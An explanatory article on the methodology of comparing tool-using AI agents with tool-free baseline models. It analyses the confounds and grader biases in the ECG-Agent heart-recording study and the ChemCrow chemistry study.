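# Comparing tool-calling AI agents with models that answer the same questions without tools

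## What the comparison is and which questions it can answer

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text and, in many cases, images. On its own, it can answer a question using only its training and the question itself. Developers therefore connect language models to outside programs such as calculators, image classifiers, databases and measurement software. A tool call is a request from the model to one of these programs, which returns its output to the model as text or an image. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can make tool calls before it answers.

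To find out whether tools help, researchers usually give the same questions to the agent and to a baseline model that answers without tools, then report the difference in their scores. Papers in medicine, chemistry and software engineering have reported large gains for agents. The difference is hard to interpret because the two systems rarely differ only in their tools.

### How a tool call works

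*ECG-Agent* (Chung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. For example, a user might ask it for the heart rate in a recording.

1. The application sends the model the question together with a description of each available tool. In the definition of *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), this description includes the tool's name, what it does and the parameters it accepts. One of the tools here is a program that measures ECGs.
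2. The model generates a structured request that contains the name of the measurement program and the values for its parameters, such as which recording to measure.
3. The application runs the program. The program locates the tall spike that each heartbeat leaves in the trace and divides 60 by the average gap between spikes in seconds. A gap of 0.83 seconds gives 72 beats per minute.
4. The application adds this number to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
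5. The model either requests another tool or writes its reply, which in this case states a heart rate of 72.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for software developers, describes the same loop. The model only emits requests, and other code carries them out. An agent can therefore use a language model that cannot process the recording, and Chung and colleagues built theirs on models that handle only text.

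The baseline model gets the same question but no measurement program. If it accepts ECGs as input, it has to estimate the heart rate from its internal encoding of the signal. Chung and colleagues argue that such encodings often lose the fine detail that measurements depend on. If it accepts only text, it can offer general knowledge, for instance that most adults at rest have a heart rate between 60 and 100 beats per minute.

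A working tool does not guarantee a right answer, because the model still has to call it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B how many heavy atoms a molecule has and gave it a program that counts them. They worded the instructions in five ways. Under four wordings, the model called the program and answered correctly. Under the fifth, it counted the atoms in prose, reached its output limit before calling the program, and got the answer wrong.

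### What goes into a score

The score of either system depends on at least six things:

S = f(B, T, I, U, C, G)

| Factor | What it covers | How it can differ in the heart-rate example |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone (B) | The language model itself, apart from its tools and instructions | A small open model in the agent, a large commercial model as the baseline |
| Training (T) | Any further training for the task | Training on ECG conversations for the agent only |
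| Information access (I) | Everything the system can draw on: the question, images or signals, documents, tool outputs | Only the agent receives the measured number |
| Tool interface (U) | The prompts, call format and turn-taking through which a model uses tools | The agent has to produce valid requests, while the baseline writes plain text |
| Computing budget (C) | How much text the system may generate, and in how many attempts or calls | Several rounds of generation for the agent, one for the baseline |
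| Grader (G) | The person, program or model that scores the answers | The same for both systems, but possibly kinder to one style of answer |

A plain comparison of an agent with a baseline measures f(B₁, T₁, I₁, U₁, C₁, G) − f(B₀, T₀, I₀, U₀, C₀, G). Up to five factors differ between the two terms, and each can change a score by as much as the gains that papers attribute to tools.

A difference in training can be mistaken for an effect of tools. *DeepTumorVQA* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a small medical model, Meissa-4B, on multiple-choice questions about CT scans. The model answered 38.2% correctly without further training or tools, and 63.8% after training on examples of correct tool use and with tools that returned expert measurements. This gain of more than 25 points does not measure the effect of the tools, because the same model reached 66.3% without tools after training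 on the benchmark's own questions. That tool-free version had far more training examples than the agent, so it is not a matched control either (a matched control differs from the agent in one respect only).

Most of the evidence on the tool interface comes from coding agents. These agents run in a harness, or scaffold, which is the software that assembles the prompts, passes on tool calls and decides when to stop. Changing the harness can therefore affect the computing budget and part of the information access as well as the interface. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of the same model run in different harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. By comparison, six leading models in the standardised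 harness scored within 4.9 points of one another. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports harness effects of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on the related SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds a median spread of 15.6 points for the same model across harnesses. This evidence is weaker because it comes from leaderboard entries by different teams, and even repeat submissions of the same model and harness differed by a median of 5.4 points.

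An agent also tends to get more computation per question, and extra computation alone can raise accuracy. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared elaborate coding agents with simply rerunning GPT-4, up to five times and with a little more randomness each time, whenever its code failed the example tests. On 164 programming problems, they found no significant difference in accuracy between this procedure and the best agent, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much as the procedure.

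*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) used a placebo to isolate the effect of information access. Nine models had to find the code that a software fix should change. In some runs, they also had tools for searching the project's structure. In the placebo runs, these tools kept their names and output format but returned random code from the same project. The placebo made no detectable difference for most models and made two small models worse. The real tools beat the placebo for eight of the nine models, so the gain came from what the tools returned.

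Bellam's results also show that the factors interact. The same tools added 10.1 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and only 2.6 for a model with 32 billion from the same family, because the larger model usually found the code anyway. There is no single value of a tool to look up and subtract. Suppose that only the backbone and the information access differ between an agent and its baseline. The gap then splits as follows:

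f(B₁, I₁) − f(B₀, I₀) = [f(B₁, I₁) − f(B₁, I₀)] + [f(B₁, I₀) − f(B₀, I₀)]

The left-hand bracket is what the tools' information adds to the score of the agent's backbone, and the right-hand bracket is the difference between the two backbones' scores without that information. Both contain f(B₁, I₀), the score of the agent's backbone without the tools. If a paper omits this score, readers can't separate the two effects. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach and writes the gap as the sum of the effects of the prompt format, the calling protocol and the execution of the tools.

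### Three questions and the baseline for each

The factors a comparison should hold fixed depend on what the reader wants to learn. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to decide a test's purpose before anything else. Comparisons of agents with tool-free models serve three purposes, and each needs a different baseline.

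One purpose of the comparison is to decide which system to deploy. A clinic that wants software to answer questions about ECGs should compare the agent with the best available alternative of any kind. Both systems should run as their developers would run them, with their best prompts and tools, and the comparison should include the price per answer. Kapoor and colleagues call this downstream evaluation and distinguish it from the scientific study of models, for which changing prices are a nuisance. The best alternative may well be a larger model. Bellam tested whether the 4-billion-parameter model with the added tools could replace the 32-billion-parameter model with only text search and file reading. The smaller model scored 4.6 points lower, and the data could not rule out a shortfall of more than five points, the limit Bellam had set in advance as tolerable. The shortfall also varied with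 the prompt, from 7.4 points under one wording to 0.4 under another.

Another purpose is to learn what tools add to a given model, in which case the baseline is the same backbone without tools. In *PRIOR* (2026), for example, each trained model answers the same 6,431 questions twice, once with up to eight tool calls allowed and once with the tool descriptions removed. The average includes questions on which the model never calls a tool, so the result measures the value of having tools available.

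Removing the tools can itself cause a problem if the model was trained to rely on them, because the baseline then has to work in an unfamiliar way. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two baselines for agents that process images with code. One is the agent itself, instructed to write no code, and the other is a separate model trained without tools on data from the same pool. Of the problems that one agent solved with tools, 93% were also solved by at least one baseline, and for another agent the figure was 96%. Using two baselines raises this overlap somewhat, because it gives two chances to solve each problem.

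The last purpose is to learn what calling tools adds beyond the information they return. The baseline for this is the same backbone model with the tool outputs already in its prompt. In the heart-rate example, the prompt would contain the recording's measured rate of 72, and the model would only have to use it.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran enough conditions to address all three purposes with one set of data. Their molecule test has 504 questions with four options each, so random guessing would score about 0.25. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the wordings and four ways of writing the molecules.

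| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.43 |
| Written reasoning, then the answer | 0.52 |
| Tools available | 0.92 |
| Tools available, but every tool returns "no information" | 0.44 |
| Tool report already in the prompt | 0.99 |

Tools raise this model's score by 0.40 over a baseline that may reason in writing first. The gain appears to be 0.49 over a baseline that answers directly, but that figure includes improvement that comes from reasoning alone. Empty tools bring no such gain, so the improvement depends on the tools' reports. Having to call the tools, rather than receiving the same information directly, lowers this model's score by 0.07 because it sometimes fails to make the call. For Phi-4, the loss is 0.23.

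For deployment, the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B is a better choice than the 8B agent on accuracy alone, because it scores 1.00 with the same tools. Questions in this fixed form don't require a language model, since the chemistry program that serves as the tool gives the reference answer every time. The researchers used the same software to produce those answers.

The researchers could put the right report in the prompt only because they knew which tool suited each question. In a deployed system, someone or something has to make that choice, and an agent makes it when it calls the tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore treat the supplied report as a control, not as a usable system. The 0.07 loss from calling comes from leaving that choice to the model on questions where the right tool is obvious, so it has little bearing on tasks where the main difficulty is finding the right tool.

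Whether the common complaint that a baseline is unfair holds depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer. Suppose a clinic uses a general chatbot with no ECG training and no measurement program, and a developer offers it a specialised agent with both. If the chatbot is the best alternative, it is the right baseline for the clinic, which has no reason to care whether the improvement comes from the training, the backbone or the tools. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on harnesses, similarly argue that an agent's score is a well-defined property of the whole package but not of the model inside it. A researcher who uses the same chatbot to measure what tools add, or what calling them adds, will get a wrong answer because several factors have changed together, as they do in the comparison in *ECG-Agent*. The right baseline for measuring what the tools add is the agent's own backbone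 without tools, but if no clinic would consider buying that system, a large win over it is a poor reason to deploy the agent.

### How graders score the answers

Any comparison needs a way to decide which answers are right. In exact-match scoring, a simple program compares an option letter or a number with the reference answer, sometimes with a tolerance. This is inexpensive and repeatable, but it suits only answers with a fixed form, and it can still bias a comparison. In Bellam's development runs, 46% of the code locations that agents named without the added tools were not valid identifiers, against 13% with one set of tools. He repaired the formatting before scoring so that the tools would not get credit for printing names that a model could copy. Human graders can judge free text, but this takes time and money, and experts may disagree. An AI grader is a language model that scores or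 compares answers, often against a reference answer. Chung and colleagues used one to score each reply for accuracy, meaning agreement with the reference, and for completeness, meaning how much of the reference it covers. AI graders can handle thousands of free-text answers, but Epoch AI warns that the choice of grading model can change results considerably, and some graders favour longer answers over shorter ones of equal quality. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends applying the same criteria and graders to every system, even where the purpose of the test justifies different prompts. The scoring method can affect the result even for a short reply. Suppose a model gives a heart rate of 72, and the reference answer gives 71 and adds that the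 rhythm is regular. The reply would fail a strict match but pass with a tolerance of two beats, and an AI grader could rate it high for accuracy and low for completeness.

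## A heart-tracing agent scored against models that answer directly

In January 2026, Chung and colleagues reported that ECG-Agent, the system behind the heart-rate example, answers questions about heart recordings more accurately than three models without tools. On standard hospital recordings, its largest version scored 3.54 out of 5 for accuracy, while the best baseline scored 2.48. The systems differ in backbone, training and input as well as in tools. Google's Gemini models wrote the test conversations and reference answers, served as one of the baselines, and graded the replies.

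### The agent and its three tools

A standard ECG records the heart from 12 angles, called leads, and needs at least ten electrodes on the body. Smartwatches typically record only Lead I, and wearable patches record Lead II. Chung and colleagues tested their agents in all three set-ups. They wanted an agent that could run on a phone, so they tried Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion as backbones.

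The agents can call up to three tools:

- The classifier is a neural network that reads the recording and returns diagnoses, such as premature beats. It uses a pre-training method that Oh, Chung and colleagues introduced in *Lead-agnostic Self-supervised Learning for Local and Global Representations of Electrocardiogram* (2022). The network first learns from recordings without diagnoses, while the method blanks out leads at random so that the network can later cope with only one or two.
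- The measurement program from the heart-rate example is NeuroKit2, an open-source toolbox that also measures the intervals between the waves within a heartbeat.
- The explanation tool, SpectralX, marks the stretch of the recording that led the classifier to its diagnosis. It handles only one lead at a time, so the 12-lead agents do without it.

The agents' replies sometimes misstate what a tool returned. Gemini-2.5-Pro compared the replies with the tool outputs, and they matched in 85% to 89% of cases for the 12-lead agents and 91% to 94% for the single-lead agents. Chung and colleagues report how well the explanation tool locates three kinds of abnormality, but they give no such figures for the classifier or the measurement program. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the agents' wrong answers began with a wrong tool output.

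### The dialogues and the reference answers

The questions come from synthetic conversations. Chung and colleagues studied about 1,000 real online medical consultations and chose seven topics. They wrote 20 scripts that set the order of events in a conversation. In one script, the user asks about the ECG, the agent calls the classifier and replies, and the two say goodbye. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote each dialogue from a topic, a script and one of three levels of English. A physician identified the diagnoses that each lead set-up can detect.

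This produced 21,837 dialogues about recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection from Germany. Chung and colleagues used 80% of the dialogues to train the agents, 10% to monitor training and 10% to test them. The training examples contained the agent's next action, a short line of reasoning, and the tool output or reply that followed, so the agents learned how to phrase a reply as well as when to call a tool.

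Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the reference answers, using cardiologists' labels in PTB-XL for questions about diagnoses and the output of Uni-G for questions about measurements. Uni-G is a different program from NeuroKit2, and the two may disagree. Unlike in the molecule test, an agent can therefore lose marks even when it reports its tool's output faithfully, which puts the agents at a slight disadvantage.

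Gemini-2.5-Pro also graded the replies for accuracy and completeness, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the baselines have no tools, Chung and colleagues scored their direct answers to the same queries that trigger a tool call in the agent. It is unclear whether the script or the agent's own behaviour determines which queries count. If the agent's behaviour does, queries on which it wrongly skipped its tool would be left out, making the agent look better than it is. The effect is probably small, since the agents chose the scripted action in 89% to 95% of turns.

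### The scores

Gemini-2.5-Flash is a general-purpose model with no special training on ECGs. The other two baselines, PULSE and GEM, are ECG models with about 7 billion parameters each. The first six rows below cover replies to questions that need the classifier or the measurement program. The last two rows give averages over the three lead set-ups for turns that need no tool.

| Turns | Score | Gemini-2.5-Flash | PULSE | GEM | Agent, 1B | Agent, 3B | Agent, 8B | Agent, 32B |
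|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, 12 leads | Accuracy | 1.85 | 2.27 | 2.48 | 3.44 | 3.45 | 3.50 | 3.54 |
| | Completeness | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.02 | 2.59 | 2.64 | 2.57 | 2.65 |
| Tool needed, Lead I | Accuracy | 2.69 | 1.85 | 1.62 | 3.76 | 3.71 | 3.51 | 3.76 |
| | Completeness | 3.02 | 1.61 | 1.47 | 2.70 | 2.84 | 2.75 | 2.80 |
| Tool needed, Lead II | Accuracy | 2.52 | 1.88 | 1.64 | 3.76 | 3.88 | 3.63 | 3.81 |
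| | Completeness | 2.95 | 1.74 | 1.69 | 2.85 | 3.00 | 2.84 | 2.94 |
| No tool needed | Accuracy | 4.25 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 3.71 | 3.68 | 3.59 | 3.78 |
| | Completeness | 4.53 | 1.74 | 1.62 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2.58 | 2.60 |

On questions that need a tool, every agent beats every baseline on accuracy by at least 0.8 points. Completeness scores are much closer. On Lead I, Gemini scores 3.02 and no agent scores above 2.84. On Lead II, three of the four agents also fall slightly short of Gemini's 2.95, although Chung and colleagues describe Lead I as the only exception to the agents' advantage. On turns that need no tool, Gemini is ahead on both scores, by almost two points on completeness.

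The 32B agent's advantage over PULSE and GEM does not seem to come mainly from its tools, because it is slightly smaller on the turns that need them. Averaged over the lead set-ups, the agent beats PULSE on accuracy by 1.70 points where a tool is needed and by 1.92 where none is, and it beats GEM by 1.79 and 2.03. The comparison is imperfect, because a reply without a tool call can draw on tool results from earlier in the conversation. Still, PULSE and GEM seem to handle these conversations badly in general. Chung and colleagues attribute PULSE's weak results to its training on single questions, whereas follow-up questions here depend on earlier turns. Gemini is the more informative baseline, because it handles the conversations well and falls behind on accuracy only where a tool is needed.

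### How many turns have to need a tool

Whether the agent or Gemini gives better answers overall depends on what users ask. Suppose a share p of all replies needs a tool. Let g be the agent's lead over Gemini on those replies and d its shortfall on the rest. The two systems have the same average score when

p × g = (1 − p) × d, so p = d / (g + d)

With the three lead set-ups weighted equally, the 32B agent's accuracy on tool questions averages (3.54 + 3.76 + 3.81) / 3 = 3.70 and Gemini's averages (1.85 + 2.69 + 2.52) / 3 = 2.35, so the agent leads by 1.35. On the other turns, the agent trails by 4.25 − 3.78 = 0.47. The break-even share of tool questions is therefore 0.47 / (1.35 + 0.47), or about 26%.

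The agent averages 2.80 on tool questions and Gemini 2.74, so the agent leads by about 0.05. On the other turns it trails by 4.53 − 2.60 = 1.93, and the break-even share rises to about 97%.

| Agent | Accuracy: lead with tools | Accuracy: shortfall without | Break-even share | Completeness: lead with tools | Completeness: shortfall without | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.30 | 0.54 | 29% | −0.03 | 1.96 | None |
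| 3B | 1.33 | 0.57 | 30% | 0.08 | 1.96 | 96% |
| 8B | 1.19 | 0.66 | 36% | −0.02 | 1.95 | None |
| 32B | 1.35 | 0.47 | 26% | 0.05 | 1.93 | 97% |

The 1B and 8B agents have no break-even share for completeness because they trail Gemini on both kinds of turn. In a conversation where half the replies need a tool, the 32B agent would average higher than Gemini for accuracy (3.74 against 3.30) but lower for completeness (2.70 against 3.64).

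The 26% figure is fairly robust because it rests on large differences. The 97% figure depends on a lead of 0.05 points, and Chung and colleagues give no margins of error. A slightly larger lead would lower the break-even share by a few points, and a slightly smaller one would mean there is no break-even share. Even with the larger lead, the agent would need a conversation made up almost entirely of tool questions to match Gemini on completeness.

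### Training and the missing runs

The agents trained on dialogues like those in the test, and Gemini did not, which probably raises the agents' accuracy. For example, they could learn which diagnoses are common in PTB-XL and guess a likely one when unsure. But a text-only model can't learn from fine-tuning what a particular test recording shows, so the agents still need their tools for that. No trained agent was tested without its tools, so it is unknown how well one would do on educated guesses alone.

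No run gives Gemini the tools either, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the backbone, the training or the tools. If Gemini with the same tools matched the agents, the accuracy lead would come from the tools, and a clinic would have little reason to prefer a fine-tuned agent on quality alone. If Gemini still fell short, the training would explain part of the lead.

Another test suggests how Gemini might do. Chung and colleagues gave it the conversation so far and asked it to predict the next action, such as calling the classifier. Its choice matched the script in 71% of turns with 12 leads, 67% with Lead I and 68% with Lead II. An untrained Gemini would therefore choose differently from the agents fairly often. The test counts any departure from the script as an error, so some of those choices may be reasonable. A simpler run would put the tool outputs in Gemini's prompt.

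Comparing the four agents partly controls for the backbone, since they share tools and training data. The 1B agent averages 3.65 for accuracy on tool questions, and the 32B agent averages 3.70. A backbone 32 times as large makes almost no difference, so the agents' lead over Gemini is unlikely to come from better backbones. The remaining explanations are the tools, the training and how Gemini received the recordings.

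### What the systems received and what they had already seen

Chung and colleagues don't say how they presented the recordings to each baseline, and the baselines accept different inputs. PULSE, which Liu, Bai and colleagues introduced in *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images* (2024), reads pictures of ECGs. Lan, Wu and colleagues explain in *GEM* (2025) that GEM takes both the raw signal and a picture of all 12 leads. Gemini could have received a plot or a list of numbers. An unsuitable format would lower a baseline's score and so exaggerate the benefit of the tools.

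The single-lead results make this a concern for the two ECG models. Between the 12-lead and Lead I tests, GEM's accuracy fell from 2.48 to 1.62 and PULSE's from 2.27 to 1.85. Gemini's rose from 1.85 to 2.69, and all four agents improved at least slightly. The single-lead questions are probably easier, because they cover only the diagnoses that one lead can reveal. PULSE and GEM still did worse, as one would expect if they received recordings that didn't fit their design. Oh and colleagues filled in missing leads with zeros when they tested their own classifier. Chung and colleagues don't state whether they did the same for GEM.

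Another problem is that the classifier may have learned from the recordings used to test the agents. In the 2022 work, Oh and colleagues pre-trained it on six collections, including PTB-XL, but kept some PTB-XL patients out for a separate test. This pre-training uses no diagnoses, so on its own it would give the agents only a small advantage.

Training with diagnoses matters more. Oh and colleagues took their labelled examples from two other collections, but ECG-Agent's classifier has to return diagnoses from PTB-XL's own list, so its labelled examples probably came from PTB-XL. Chung and colleagues don't state which recordings they used. The number of dialogues equals the number of recordings that *Domain Knowledge is Power* (2025) gives for PTB-XL, which suggests one dialogue per recording. If the classifier was trained on the whole collection, its training data included the correct diagnosis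 for every test recording, and the agents' accuracy on those questions would be too high, possibly by a lot. If it was trained only on recordings outside the test set, the scores are valid for PTB-XL, though they may still overstate the agent's accuracy on other hospitals' recordings.

The same overlap could help two of the baselines. Liu and colleagues trained PULSE on about 149,000 examples from PTB-XL and another 139,000 from ECG-QA, a set of questions built on PTB-XL. Lan and colleagues trained GEM on PULSE's data plus 30,000 examples from elsewhere. Both models may therefore have been trained on some of the test recordings and their diagnoses, but they still scored poorly.

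NeuroKit2 applies fixed signal-processing rules, so the measurement questions largely avoid the problem. Separate scores for the measurement questions would show whether the agents still lead when the classifier isn't involved. Chung and colleagues report only the average over both kinds of question.

### Gemini as author, contestant and grader

An AI grader may favour answers from its own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families compare one another's answers to the same questions. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's grader than from the others. Differences in quality and length did not explain the effect, which was largest for Gemma, Google's family of open models. If Gemini-2.5-Pro has a similar preference, it scored Gemini-2.5-Flash too high, and the agents' real lead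 in accuracy is larger than reported.

Not all graders favour their own family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT graders scored their own families higher, but Llama and Mistral graders did not. Results on medical answers are especially mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much graders over-credit models from their own family, with values above 1 indicating favouritism. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the values range from 0.72 for one Llama grader to 1.22 for a small Gemma model. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) cites a finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured its own answers on programming tasks but not on medical ones. Any bias in the ECG test most likely favours Gemini, but confirming this would require a second grader from another family.

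The agents may have benefited from a related bias, since they learned to write from Gemini-2.5-Flash's dialogues. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that graders favour models trained on text from the grader's own family. They trained the same small model on text from different sources and compared the win rates that different graders gave it. When a grader had written the training text itself, the win rates it gave the resulting model were on average 23.6% above the mean of the two graders' rates. The excess was 8.9% in a set-up much closer to ECG-Agent's, where GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash wrote the text and GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-1.5-Pro graded.

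This bias would help the agents against PULSE and GEM, which were trained partly on text by Llama and GPT models. It should matter less against Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose replies have the same style. Li and colleagues also found the least bias on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and a question about heart rate is more like those than like an essay prompt.

Gemini-2.5-Pro both wrote the reference answers and graded the replies, so if it misinterprets a diagnostic label in a reference, it may accept the same mistake in a reply. The references also determine what counts as a complete answer. If Gemini-2.5-Pro tends to add certain background or advice, and the baseline, Gemini-2.5-Flash, does too, the baseline would score higher on completeness because of that similarity.

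Chung and colleagues checked the grader against one human annotator on 300 dialogues, using a rank correlation. A value of 1 means that the two ranked the replies in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.70 for accuracy and 0.46 for completeness. They conclude that the grader is a reliable stand-in for human judgement. That is reasonable for the large differences in accuracy, but the correlation for completeness is too weak to support conclusions from gaps of a few hundredths of a point.

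Low agreement doesn't in itself favour either system, because random errors tend to cancel out over many replies. A single correlation over all replies is a poor way to detect a consistent preference for one system, which would not cancel out. Average human and AI scores for each system would be more useful. The annotator also worked from the same reference answers as the grader, so the check can't reveal errors in those answers.

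### Answer length as a possible explanation

Gemini's lead on turns without tools is four times as large for completeness as for accuracy. The four agents differ greatly in size but all score between 2.57 and 2.60 for completeness on these turns, so something they share probably limits their scores, most likely their training. If the replies in the synthetic dialogues are short, the agents learned to write short replies, which cover less of the reference answer. Gemini had no such training and may have written longer replies. That would also explain why Gemini's completeness is higher than its accuracy in every row of the results, while the agents' completeness is always lower than their accuracy.

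Chung and colleagues don't report how long the replies were, so this remains a hypothesis. Other possible explanations are that Gemini is better at general conversation and that the agents do worse on some questions because they have tools they don't need, an effect measured in a later section.

Even if Gemini's replies turn out to be longer, the grader may have been right to prefer them, because a longer reply can cover more of what the user needs to know and so deserve a higher completeness score. A grader with length bias would reward the extra length itself. Researchers could test for this bias by padding the agents' replies with text that adds no information and grading them again. If the padded replies score higher, the grader has length bias, and statistical methods can then correct for it.

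The result could change the break-even share considerably. If length bias had added half a point to Gemini's completeness on both kinds of turn, removing it would leave the 32B agent ahead by 0.55 on tool questions and behind by 1.43 on the rest. The agent would then match Gemini overall when about 72% of replies needed a tool.

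## Chemistry questions: expert graders and an AI grader disagree

In 2023, a team of chemists and computer scientists connected GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools and compared the resulting agent, ChemCrow, with GPT-4 alone. Human graders gave ChemCrow's answers much higher marks, but an AI grader rated the two about the same at first and in a later version rated GPT-4 higher. The main difficulty with this comparison is deciding which graders to believe. It avoids two of the problems with the ECG test, because both systems use the same backbone and neither had extra training.

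### The tasks and the two sets of scores

The first version of ChemCrow had 13 tools and 12 test tasks (Bran, Cox and colleagues, *ChemCrow*, 2023). The published version has 18 tools and 14 tasks (Bran, Cox and colleagues, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, 2024). The tools search the web and the literature, run Python code, look up structures and prices, predict the products of reactions, plan syntheses and check for hazards. ChemCrow could also send procedures to a robotic laboratory, which used them to make an insect repellent and three known catalysts.

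The tasks cover synthesis, molecular design and chemical logic. One is to find a way to make the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and work out what the ingredients cost, and another is to predict whether a reaction will succeed. Bran and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as an expert chemist and told ChemCrow to favour its tools over its own knowledge.

For the 2023 version, the researchers graded the answers themselves. They gave ChemCrow 9.25 out of 10 for accuracy and GPT-4 4.79. For task completion, they gave ChemCrow 9.62 and GPT-4 6.87. The researchers acknowledged that impartial chemists should repeat the grading, and they recruited four expert chemists for the published version. The chemists rated the correctness of the chemistry, the quality of the reasoning and how fully each answer completed the task. They also chose the answer they preferred for each task.

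The panel preferred ChemCrow on most tasks. It preferred GPT-4 only on easy ones, such as making paracetamol, where GPT-4 could probably reproduce a well-known recipe. The two systems scored about the same for reasoning, as one would expect since they use the same underlying model.

Later summaries don't always separate the two rounds of grading. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* gives accuracy scores of 9.24 and 4.79 "under human evaluation". These match the researchers' own grades from 2023, not the panel's.

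Bran and colleagues used a small sample of 14 tasks. They developed the tasks with chemists partly to test the use of chemistry tools, which favours the agent. The panel's averages come from 56 ratings, but these are four ratings of each task, so they are weaker evidence about new tasks than ratings of 56 separate tasks would be. ChemCrow's answers also vary between runs. In five runs of one task, it found the right reaction products every time but misread one of them twice.

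### Why the AI grader disagreed

The AI grader, EvaluatorGPT, was GPT-4 with instructions to mark two students' work as a teacher would. In the 2023 version of the paper, it gave the agent and GPT-4 without tools about the same average score, but in the published version it favoured GPT-4 without tools.

Bran and colleagues attribute this to fluent, complete-sounding answers and to a grader that lacks the chemistry knowledge to check them. Their best example is Takemoto's catalyst, one of the compounds the robot made. ChemCrow proposed a single step, mixing two ingredients in a solvent and stirring them for 24 hours at 25°C. GPT-4 proposed six steps, several of them unnecessary, that don't produce the catalyst. EvaluatorGPT gave GPT-4 the higher grade and wrote that its answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

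EvaluatorGPT's instructions may also explain part of the disagreement. Bran and colleagues asked it to judge the thought process and whether the answer addressed the whole task, but not to check the chemistry. The panel did rate correctness, so the two sets of scores partly measure different things. But the panel also put ChemCrow ahead on completing the task, which is close to what EvaluatorGPT had to judge, so the instructions can't explain all of the disagreement.

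The atorvastatin task suggests that the grader could detect omissions that a reader with no chemistry would notice, but not errors in the chemistry. In the 2023 version, it gave ChemCrow a 9 and GPT-4 a 6, because GPT-4 had left out exact ingredient names and prices. It didn't mention that GPT-4's route fails to produce atorvastatin, or that one step needs a ring structure that the molecule doesn't yet have.

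Bran and colleagues didn't run the experiments that would distinguish between these explanations. They could have rewritten both answers in the same style, asked the grader about correctness, or given it a reference answer. Evidence from law suggests that a reference answer alone may not be enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o was given the correct analysis and graded written answers to a Polish legal exam. It still scored every answer higher than the examining committee did and missed many of the weaknesses the committee found.

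Specific criteria seem to work better. For *PRBench* (2025), experts listed what a good answer to a professional question should contain, and graders marked whether each item was present. Two of the three AI graders agreed with experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (0.60 against 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Marking answers this way requires much less expertise because the experts have already put theirs into the criteria.

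Agreement also depends on the type of answer and the choice of AI grader. In *ChemOrch* (2025), an AI grader and humans agreed on 98% to 100% of answers about molecular properties. In *MSQA* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with human graders about 77% of the time on longer answers about materials science. The smaller GPT-4o-mini missed scientific errors and often accepted long answers that were wrong, a bias measured in the next section.

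Newer models also know more chemistry than the GPT-4 of 2023. *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks strategy-aware synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* (2025) reports that large models can judge whether a synthesis route follows a chemist's strategy, although most struggle with very long routes. In *ReTRACE*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine automatic checks of the structures with a language model that looks for faults in the route, and they report that the resulting score closely tracks expert judgement. So EvaluatorGPT's failure doesn't show that current models can't grade chemistry.

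### Whether the chemists were blinded

If the chemists knew which answers came from the agent, their expectations could have influenced their ratings. According to the supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, the researchers shuffled the order of the answers for each task and had a language model summarise ChemCrow's output to hide its characteristic record of thoughts and tool calls.

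This blinding was probably incomplete. For Takemoto's catalyst, ChemCrow's answer is a short list of quantities, temperatures and times, while GPT-4's is a long description full of chemical names. A chemist who had seen a few such pairs could guess which was which, and Bran and colleagues don't report asking the panel to guess. The summary may also have made ChemCrow's answers clearer, and GPT-4's answers weren't summarized.

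The researchers also converted the names and codes of molecules into drawings. This probably helped ChemCrow, because GPT-4's names often didn't match the reactions it described, and drawings make such mismatches easier to see. Exposing real errors this way is fair, but some of GPT-4's answers needed considerable interpretation before anyone could draw them, and several readings were often possible. The more generous the reading, the higher GPT-4's ratings would have been, but Bran and colleagues don't explain how they chose.

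These problems make the size of the panel's preference uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain its direction on the harder synthesis tasks, where some of GPT-4's routes don't produce the target. For Takemoto's catalyst, the laboratory result also supports the chemists over the AI grader.

### An improved agent against its own backbone

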